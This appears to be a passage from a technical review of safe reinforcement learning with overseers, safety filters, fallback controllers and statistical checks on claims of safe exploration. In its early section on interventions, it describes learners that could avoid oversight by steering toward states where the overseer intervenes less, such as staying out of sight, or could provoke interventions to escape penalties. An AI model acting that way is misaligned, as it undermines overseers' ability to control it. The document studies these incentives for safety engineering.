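$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\eta$ sets the size of the correction. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, prove that if $a$ is the executed action, the estimates converge to the correct values for an environment without an overseer. The learner then behaves as if nobody would ever intervene.

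However, the proof requires the system to carry out every action in every state infinitely often, and a reliable overseer prevents this. The estimate for driving forward stays at its starting value. If that value is 10, the learner keeps proposing the action. The maximum in the update also carries the error back to earlier states, so the learner overestimates their value too.

If Q-learning records the proposed action instead, it takes the overseer into account. This works only if the intervention depends on nothing but the state and the proposed action. Langlois and Everitt show that knowing a method is on-policy isn't enough to tell whether it takes the overseer into account. Their example is Sarsa, an on-policy relative of Q-learning that uses the value of one next action in place of the maximum. If that action is a fresh draw from the policy, Sarsa ignores the overseer. If it is the action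 the system carries out next, Sarsa accounts for future interventions but not for one at the present step.

A learner that takes interventions into account may also find ways to avoid them. If interventions reduce its reward, it can earn more by steering towards states where the overseer intervenes less, for example by staying out of sight. This favors methods that ignore the overseer, but those methods need another way to learn about the actions the overseer blocks.

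### Blocked actions that all look the same

Many filters replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. The barrier-function filter described earlier requires a net upward acceleration of at least 4.5 m/s² when the vehicle is at 2 metres and descending at 3 m/s. It raises proposals of 1, 2 and 4 m/s² to 4.5, so they all earn the same reward. If the best action is 5 m/s², a learner that proposes 2 gets no signal to go higher, because proposing 3 would earn the same reward.

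*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing*. It particularly affects methods that improve the policy by following the slope of the estimated value, because the correct slope is zero in the blocked direction. Penalising the correction restores a nonzero slope. If the penalty is a weight $w$ times the squared size of the correction, a proposal of 2 incurs a penalty of $6.25w$ and a proposal of 3 only $2.25w$, so the learner moves towards the allowed range.

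Another approach builds the filter into the policy and calculates how each change in the proposal alters the executed action. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same as when the filter belongs to the environment. But changes in the blocked direction do not alter the executed action, so the slope is zero here too. With a deterministic-policy algorithm, leaving the filter in the environment worked clearly better on three of four simulated tasks. With extra training terms that penalise corrections, the built-in version matched or beat the other on all four, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

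In theory, a penalty on corrections does not rule out the best safe policy, because the learner can avoid the penalty by proposing safe actions itself. But a learner that explores at random near the edge of the safe region is penalized repeatedly and may learn to stay too far from that edge. Large penalties significantly reduced performance on one version of the pendulum task. In a navigation task where the shortest safe path ran close to obstacles, Markgraf and colleagues found that every form of penalty made a second algorithm perform slightly worse.

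When the overseer ends an episode, the learner loses all the reward it would still have earned. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, that loss is up to 100. But if each step gives a reward of −1, as in tasks that reward speed, ending the episode spares the learner a penalty of up to 100 and gives it an incentive to make the overseer intervene.

### A penalty near the edge of the safe set

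A learner can also receive a warning before any intervention. Akametalu and colleagues tested this in 2014 on a simulated cart that had to swing up a pendulum and balance it without leaving a one-metre track. The learner adjusted its controller to reduce a cost $C$, based on the position of the cart and the angle of the pendulum. In one version, the cost also included the safety value:

$$C_S(x,u) = C(x,u) - \kappa \ln\big(V(x) - V_L\big),$$

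where $V_L$ is the level at which the fallback takes over and the weight $\kappa$ was 0.002. The logarithm makes the extra cost negligible well inside the safe set and unlimited at the edge. Its slope with respect to the safety value is $\kappa/(V - V_L)$, which is 0.02 at a distance of 0.1 from the edge and 2 at a distance of 0.001. The reachability calculation already supplies the slopes of $V$, so the learner can tell which way to move before it meets the fallback.

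Over 100 seconds of learning, the version with the penalty triggered the fallback less often and learned the swing-up sooner. Without the penalty, interventions had been taking control away from the learner and slowing its progress. The paper shows only one learning curve for each version, so it is unclear how much the benefit would vary between runs.

This penalty applies when the learner is near the edge, even if its actions are safe, unlike a penalty on corrections. It can therefore change which policy is best. If the task requires working close to the edge, a large $\kappa$ reduces performance.

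### Switching back and forth at the boundary

The chattering seen in the quadrotor flights can leave the fallback in control most of the time. Suppose the descending vehicle is on the boundary at 1 metre and 3 m/s, there is no actual disturbance, and the learner cuts the motors whenever it has control. The fallback's full thrust raises the safety value at 1.0 m/s, because the vehicle brakes harder than it would in the worst case. When the learner regains control, the value falls at 9.5 m/s until the fallback takes over again. The fallback must therefore act about 90 per cent of the time to keep the vehicle on the boundary. The average acceleration is then 4.5 m/s², which a smooth controller could have applied steadily.

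Chattering wears out motors and fills the learner's data with the fallback's actions. The smoother filters described earlier reduce it. A predictive filter can also reduce it by considering several of the learner's future actions at once, so that it makes a small correction early instead of a large one later. For this reason, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues planned over two steps instead of one during evaluation.

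Training can also reduce abrupt changes in the commands. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a simulated quadrotor to fly a figure of eight whose reference path ran slightly outside the permitted area. When they added the filter only after training, a measure of how abruptly the motor commands changed averaged 16.4. Training with the filter and a moderate penalty on corrections reduced this to 7.5, and making the penalty 100 times larger reduced it to 3.0. Penalizing constraint violations, without any filter during training, reduced it to 3.2, but those learners violated a constraint in about three-quarters of their training steps.

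### When filtering costs no performance

Engineers often assume that a filter limits how good the learner can become, although a perfect filter, as mentioned earlier, costs no more performance than safety itself requires. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove this for a learner trained with the filter on. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the action that the system carries out when the learner proposes $a$ in state $s$, and let $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the set of actions that are certain to keep the system in the largest possible safe set. A *perfect* filter always returns an action in $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ and leaves every action already in that set unchanged. The learner can therefore obtain every safe action by proposing it, and can obtain nothing else, so

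$$\max_{a}\big\{r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma E[V(s')]\big\} = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\big\{r(s,a) + \gamma E[V(s')]\big\}.$$

In this equation $V$ is the expected return, not the safety value. The left side describes learning with the filter, and the right side describes an ideal learner that considers only safe actions. Each equation has a single solution for $V$, so the best achievable return is the same in both cases. If the learner comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return with the filter on, the filtered policy's return is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's.

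The paper's summary describes a "sufficiently permissive" filter, but the theorem requires a perfect one. A stricter filter may exclude the best safe policy, and the theorem does not bound the resulting loss. The theorem also assumes that every episode starts in the safe set, rewards are bounded, and the environment and filter do not change over time. A filter that the overseer recomputes during learning violates the last assumption until the updates stop, as does a threshold that rises as interventions decline. The learning algorithm must also converge on ordinary problems and still explore enough when the filter is on. The result covers long-run performance but not how quickly the learner reaches it.

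Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks, using five training runs for each method. A filter that simulated the fallback's response to each action had no violations, and a filter that relied on a learned safety value had some. Both reached at least as much reward as methods without a filter. In a task that rewarded fast driving near a wall, the first filter also made learning much faster, apparently because the learner lost less time to crashes. However, the fallback and the safety value took two million steps of separate training, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 for each task. The violation counts exclude this separate training.

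### Training and deploying with the same filter

The proof for one learner does not cover a robot with an opponent, where the opponent's behaviour affects both safety and success. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, studied a game in which two four-legged robots race to each other's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Their method, S2C, first trains a filter against a simulated adversary that tries to cause failures. It then trains the game policies with the filter on and deploys them with the same filter.

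Their theorem concerns a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. It states that an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game when both players use only safe policies. Suppose one player could gain in the original game by switching to another safe policy. A perfect filter would leave that policy's actions unchanged, so the player could make the same gain in the filtered game, which contradicts the equilibrium. The theorem assumes perfect filters, a start from which both players can stay safe, and a rule that always blames exactly one player for a collision. It does not protect against an opponent willing to act unsafely.

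Wu and colleagues compared S2C with methods that learn safety and the game together, with and without the filter at deployment. The second game in the table has one attacker and one defender. A game counts as safe if the robot itself commits no violation.

| Training method | Filter at deployment | Race: won | Race: safe | Attack and defence: won | Attack and defence: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
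| S2C | Yes | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Episode ends at a violation | No | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Episode ends at a violation | Yes | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Penalty for violations | No | 52.8% | 75.9% | 51.4% | 68.9% |
| Penalty for violations | Yes | 53.5% | 89.2% | 41.6% | 76.6% |

Adding the filter only at deployment usually made the robots safer, but it hardly changed how often they won the race and often made them worse at attack and defence. These policies had trained without the filter, so they kept proposing actions that it overrode. S2C policies had learned tactics that worked with the filter. S2C robots still committed a violation in at least one game in ten, so the learned filter was far from perfect and the theorem does not directly explain their results.

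With a real robot playing against a person, S2C succeeded in seven of ten trials in each role, attacker and defender. The next best method succeeded in five as attacker and six as defender. S2C had no violation in eight trials as attacker and nine as defender. Ten trials per role are too few to establish the size of the advantage, but they show that the policies could work against an opponent they had not trained against.

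### What happens when the filter is removed

A policy that has learned to work with a filter may depend on it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured this dependence by testing their simulated quadrotors with and without the filter. The highest possible return was 250.

| Training | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
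| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The policy that performed best with the filter performed very poorly without it. Larger penalties removed this dependence on average, but every group still violated constraints once the filter was off, including the two whose return hardly changed. The reward measured only how closely the quadrotor followed its path, so a good return was no evidence of safety.

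This kind of dependence is consistent with the optimality theorem, because the theorem compares policies only while the filter is running. When the filter corrects an action, the reward is the same whether the learner proposed something slightly wrong or disastrous. The robot beside the drop, for example, can earn the maximum reward of 5 by proposing to drive forward every time.

A low intervention rate also doesn't show that the filter has become redundant. If the filter blocks only one action in 10,000, but each blocked action would have caused a failure, a long run without the filter will probably fail. The rate can also rise again if learning continues, as it did for the Pong learner that forgot its penalties.

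Removing the filter is defensible when failures do little harm, as in a simulator, or when engineers have shown that the finished policy is safe by itself. With a model and a disturbance bound, they can check the finished policy using the same calculation that tests a fallback. The policy must then stop learning, because the result applies only to the version they checked. Without such a model, they can test the policy with the filter off in a simulator or another setting where failures do no harm. Otherwise the filter should stay on, and training with the same filter lets the learner perform as well as it can under that constraint.

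## Checking a claim that exploration was safe

Suppose a robotics team reports that its learner trained for 500 episodes without a violation, and that the method is safe with 99 per cent probability. The claim combines a test record with a theorem. Anyone evaluating it should first check how the team defined failure, because a record or theorem about the wrong event doesn't show that exploration was safe.

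### What counts as a failure

A guarantee covers only the constraints the designer built into the filter. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, tested barrier-function filters on simulated quadrotors and other machines. In six of the tasks, no episode violated a constraint that the filter enforced. The filter did not include every constraint, and the learner received an adjustable penalty for breaking the others, so the result does not rule out violations of those.

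It also matters whether violations are counted per step or per run. On simulated running robots, the same type of filter let the robot break its speed limit on up to 2.4 per cent of steps. If each run lasts 1,000 steps, a rate of 2.4 per cent could mean 24 violations in every run, or violations at every step of 24 runs in 1,000 and none in the others.

The team should also say when it started counting failures. The counts for Dyna-SAuR leave out failures during the initial data collection. Eisele and colleagues also let two competing methods practise for an equal number of steps before counting their failures, which makes the comparison fairer.

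Finally, researchers should report whether the filter was on during the count, because a policy trained with a filter may depend on it, as *CBF-RL* (2025) also found.

### What the probability covers

A small risk per step can add up to a large risk per run. If the probability of failure at each step is $p$, given no failure so far, the probability of at least one failure in $T$ steps is

$$1-(1-p)^T \approx 1-e^{-pT}.$$

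A robot that acts 20 times a second takes a million steps in about 14 hours. If each step carries a one-in-a-million risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure in that time is 63 per cent. Keeping that chance to 1 per cent requires a risk per step of about one in 100 million, and any constant risk makes failure certain over unlimited time.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, give a guarantee for a whole run. Their overseer lets the learner act at step $t$ only if, with probability at least $1-\epsilon_t$, a fallback controller could still bring the system back to a known safe region. The theorem then adds up the tolerances:

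$$P(\text{failure by step } T) \le \sum_{t=0}^{T} \epsilon_t.$$

If the total risk over 1,000 steps is limited to 1 per cent, the risk allowed at each step is about one in 100,000. Over unlimited time, the risk allowed at each step must shrink fast enough for the sum to stay finite. If it shrinks as $1/t^2$ and the sum is 1 per cent, the risk allowed at step 1,000 is about six in a billion. The Gaussian process would have to predict extremely rare errors correctly, and no ordinary data set can confirm that it does. Eisele and colleagues claim safety only over a finite period, because the noise in their model has no maximum.

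A filter's safety margin may also rest on too little data. Conformal prediction can set the margin from $N$ recorded model errors, but a finite margin set this way cannot guarantee an error probability below $1/(N+1)$. Suppose an episode has 250 steps and four constraints, and its total risk must stay below 5 per cent. Dividing the risk equally leaves 0.005 per cent for each constraint at each step, which requires at least 19,999 recorded errors. Kushwaha and Biron had too few recorded errors for a guarantee over a whole episode on any of their quadrotor or similar control tasks.

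### Which assumptions carry the guarantee, and who checked them

An assessor should next list the theorem's assumptions and ask for the evidence behind each one. Goodall and Belardinelli assume that the user already has a fallback controller and a region in which it keeps the system safe. They compute this region with a separate program that needs a model of the system's dynamics, although their method is meant for systems whose dynamics are unknown. The assessor should ask where this model came from and how accurate it is.

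The fallback must also keep the system inside the region under every sequence of sensor errors. The paper models these errors with a normal distribution, which allows errors of any size, so the assumption can hold exactly only if no error would make the fallback steer the system out of the region.

An assumption that holds for one policy can fail for the next. Kushwaha and Biron used a Koopman model, which represents the state with a larger set of quantities whose dynamics are approximately linear. They set the filter's margin to cover the model's error on about 95 per cent of steps. The margin achieved this coverage for the policy that had collected the data, even on new episodes. For policies the learner produced later, coverage on the quadrotor tasks fell as low as 3 per cent.

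The cause was a lack of variety in the data. The data-collecting policy's actions had a standard deviation of about 0.11, but their random part had a standard deviation of only 0.02. Only about 3 per cent of the variance was independent of the state, so the fitting procedure could not separate the effects of actions from the effects of the states they depended on. For one quadrotor, the fitted model had the wrong sign for one motor's effect on vertical speed.

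Much larger random variations in the actions restored coverage to between 88 and 96 per cent on the quadrotor tasks. Such variations would be risky on a real machine, because the engineer must collect the data before the filter exists. Recalculating the margin from new data without improving the model also restored coverage, but made the margins 5 to 13 times larger. An assessor should therefore ask for the model's error in the states that the learner visited, not only in the data used to build the model.

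### Whether the code uses the bound in the proof

The software may not implement the theorem. For example, Fiedler and colleagues found that most SafeOpt programs replace the proof's multiplier with a constant, which removes the guarantee. An assessor can find the multiplier in the code, calculate the proof's value from the run's data and compare the two. If the code uses 2 and the proof requires 5.5, the theorem does not apply to the run.

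Filters can also break their own safety condition without an obvious error. When no available action satisfies the safety inequality, Kushwaha and Biron's filter allows a shortfall, called *slack*, so that it can still return an action. Their theorem covers only steps with no slack and with a model error inside the margin. A run's log should record both the slack and the model error, because otherwise steps outside the guarantee look the same as any others.

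Experiments can contain mistakes as well. Kushwaha and Biron audited an earlier version of their own study, corrected the benchmark and the learner, and repeated every experiment. They list the earlier claims that the new results do not support. Such corrections are a good reason to ask whether anyone outside the team has rerun the code.

### What happens when an assumption fails

A false assumption does not always cause an accident. Kushwaha and Biron show that a model error larger than the margin matters only when the executed action satisfies the safety inequality by too little to absorb the excess. A policy that stays far from the boundary can therefore be safe even with a poor model. Because a record without accidents from such a policy is weak evidence that the filter works, the team should also report how often the system came close to a constraint.

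The machine's actuators may also be too weak to correct a dangerous action. Before training, Kushwaha and Biron divide the largest change the actuators can make to the barrier function in one step by the filter's margin. They treat a ratio below 2 as a warning. One task worked at 1.38 and another failed at 0.91, so the threshold is only a rough guide.

A bad fallback controller can be worse than none. *SafeExplorer* (2026) tested recovery controllers that take over when a simulated robot is about to fall. With poor controllers, a two-legged walker had about three times as many falls as with PPO, a common learning algorithm, and no recovery controller. The poor controllers also kept it from learning the task. The paper recommends measuring how often a recovery controller prevents a fall before using it in training.

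The most informative test breaks an assumption on purpose. For example, a team could add weight to the machine or delay its sensor readings in a setting where a crash would do little harm. The assessor can then see whether the overseer notices the problem in time.

### How many episodes a test needs

If every episode fails independently with probability $p$, the probability of $n$ episodes without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To show at 95 per cent confidence that $p$ is below one in 1,000, the test must be long enough that a system with $p = 0.001$ would pass it at most 5 per cent of the time:

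$$0.999^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995.$$

Dividing 3 by the target failure rate gives the approximate number of clean episodes needed. Even if the robotics team's 500 clean episodes met the conditions of the test, they would therefore support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 0.6 per cent. A failure during the test does not rule out a low rate, but it makes a longer test necessary. Testers must decide in advance how many failures to allow.

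| Failures allowed | Episodes to show a rate below 1 in 100 | Episodes to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 470 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |

The 95 per cent confidence level describes the test, not the probability that the system is safe. Suppose ten teams each run 2,995 episodes on systems that fail on average once in 1,000 episodes. The chance that at least one team sees no failures is 40 per cent. If only the teams that see no failures publish, readers will think the systems are safer than they are. The same problem arises when one team tries ten versions and reports only the best.

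Kushwaha and Biron avoid this by listing the possible safety margins in advance and testing them in a fixed order, each on fresh episodes. If testing stops at the first failure, the team can accept an unsafe margin only when the first unsafe one on the list passes, which has at most a 5 per cent chance of happening. The test does not depend on the accuracy of the model, but it assumes that later episodes take place under the same conditions.

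### Why training episodes are not identical trials

During training, the policy changes from one episode to the next, and so does the probability of failure. If this probability is $p_i$ in episode $i$ and the episodes are otherwise independent, the probability of a clean record is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i) \le e^{-\sum_i p_i}.$$

About 3,000 clean training episodes therefore limit the average risk to one in 1,000, but the latest policy could be much more dangerous. Suppose the policies in the first 2,900 episodes never fail, and those in the last 100 each fail with probability 1 per cent. All 3,000 episodes would still be clean with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent.

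The episodes in a training run also depend on one another, because the outcome of each episode changes the next policy and all the episodes share the same initial data and random starting values. To predict whether another training run would be safe, an assessor has to treat the whole run as one trial. Ten runs without a failure are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure in up to 26 per cent of runs.

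Kushwaha and Biron test the finished policy by freezing it, together with its filter, and running fresh episodes. This does not measure the safety of the earlier training or of any later update. If a team wanted to test the policy after each of 100 updates, with 95 per cent confidence in all the results together, each test could have an error probability of only 0.05 per cent. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 would then take about 7,600 failure-free episodes per test, or about 760,000 in total.

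These tests would also expose the machine to policies that nobody yet knows to be safe. A policy that fails once in 1,000 episodes would fail seven or eight times, on average, in a test of 7,600. Engineers can instead test the filter in a simulator with a policy trained to cause failures. If the filter prevents failures with that policy, it will probably prevent them with ordinary learners, provided the simulator is accurate.

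### Comparing methods on the same tasks

Comparisons between computed filters and learned or taught interventions are often unfair because the methods start with different knowledge. A method with a model can avoid dangers that the others must first encounter.

*Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) compared several methods on a task with a sinkhole, using ten training runs for each. One method judged safety by planning ahead with a model and had no violations during training. Another, which learned from experience which actions were reversible, had violations in 4.0 per cent of episodes but eventually earned more reward. The planning method also earned more reward than a shield with exact knowledge of the dangers, apparently because its caution left a smaller space to explore. It intervened by ending episodes. It did this much more often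 than the exact shield early in training, less often midway through, and about equally often at the end.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested shielding in a grid world where the learner could slip into lava. The researchers used a model to calculate the risk of every action before training, and the shield blocked actions whose risk exceeded 0.01 or 0.001. The shielded learners had few violations and earned high rewards early. The unshielded learner reached a reasonable reward but violated the constraint throughout training. Only the shielded learners benefited from the model, so the experiment mainly shows how much it helps to know the risks in advance.

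In Krasowski and colleagues' pendulum and quadrotor tasks, ordinary learners also kept violating constraints after their performance had settled. The provably safe methods had no violations as long as their assumptions held, and they learned about as fast as the ordinary learners or faster. Replacing an unsafe action with one from a fallback controller required fewer interventions than moving it to the nearest safe action.

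Training a fallback controller in advance can also cause failures, and *SafeExplorer* includes them in its count. When all the pre-training failures are counted against a single training run, its method reduced failures by a factor of 21.3 on one simulated robot, 2.0 on another and 2.8 on a third. The factors rise if several learners reuse the same fallback. For example, if pre-training causes 100 falls and each later run has 20 falls instead of 240, total falls drop by a factor of 2 for one run and 8 for ten.

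Some comparisons do not report violations during training for every method. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this count for its new method but not for the competing methods, because their problem formulations do not include it. The results therefore cannot show which method explored more safely.

A filter's effect is clearer when the same policies are tested with and without it. Kushwaha and Biron took 120 policies from competing methods and added their filter after training. With the filter, 114 policies passed the safety test, compared with 78 without it. The effect on reward varied between tasks. On a three-dimensional quadrotor task, their full method earned more reward than methods that used penalties or limited expected cost, but on the running robots, a margin large enough to pass the test removed most of the reward.

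### Aviation practice and European law

ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers drones with software that has not gone through traditional safety assurance, including machine learning. It calls for a safety monitor that hands control to a recovery function. It also counts any departure from the predefined bounds as a failure. The designer must calculate where the monitor can detect misbehaviour and where the recovery function can keep the aircraft safe, and use the system only where both are possible. The designer must also measure the delays from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. Measuring them is especially important when a person acts as the recovery function, which the standard permits. The standard recommends setting an acceptable rate of false alarms and preventing frequent switching, but it leaves the required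 level of assurance to a separate safety assessment.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use and can stop it safely. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of systems that continue to learn after sale must limit the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The page also mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in many regulated products. Machinery, including many robots, now falls under a separate regulation, to which the Commission must add corresponding AI requirements that apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act does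 not apply to systems built and used solely for scientific research, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, so it would not cover a purely academic experiment in safe exploration.
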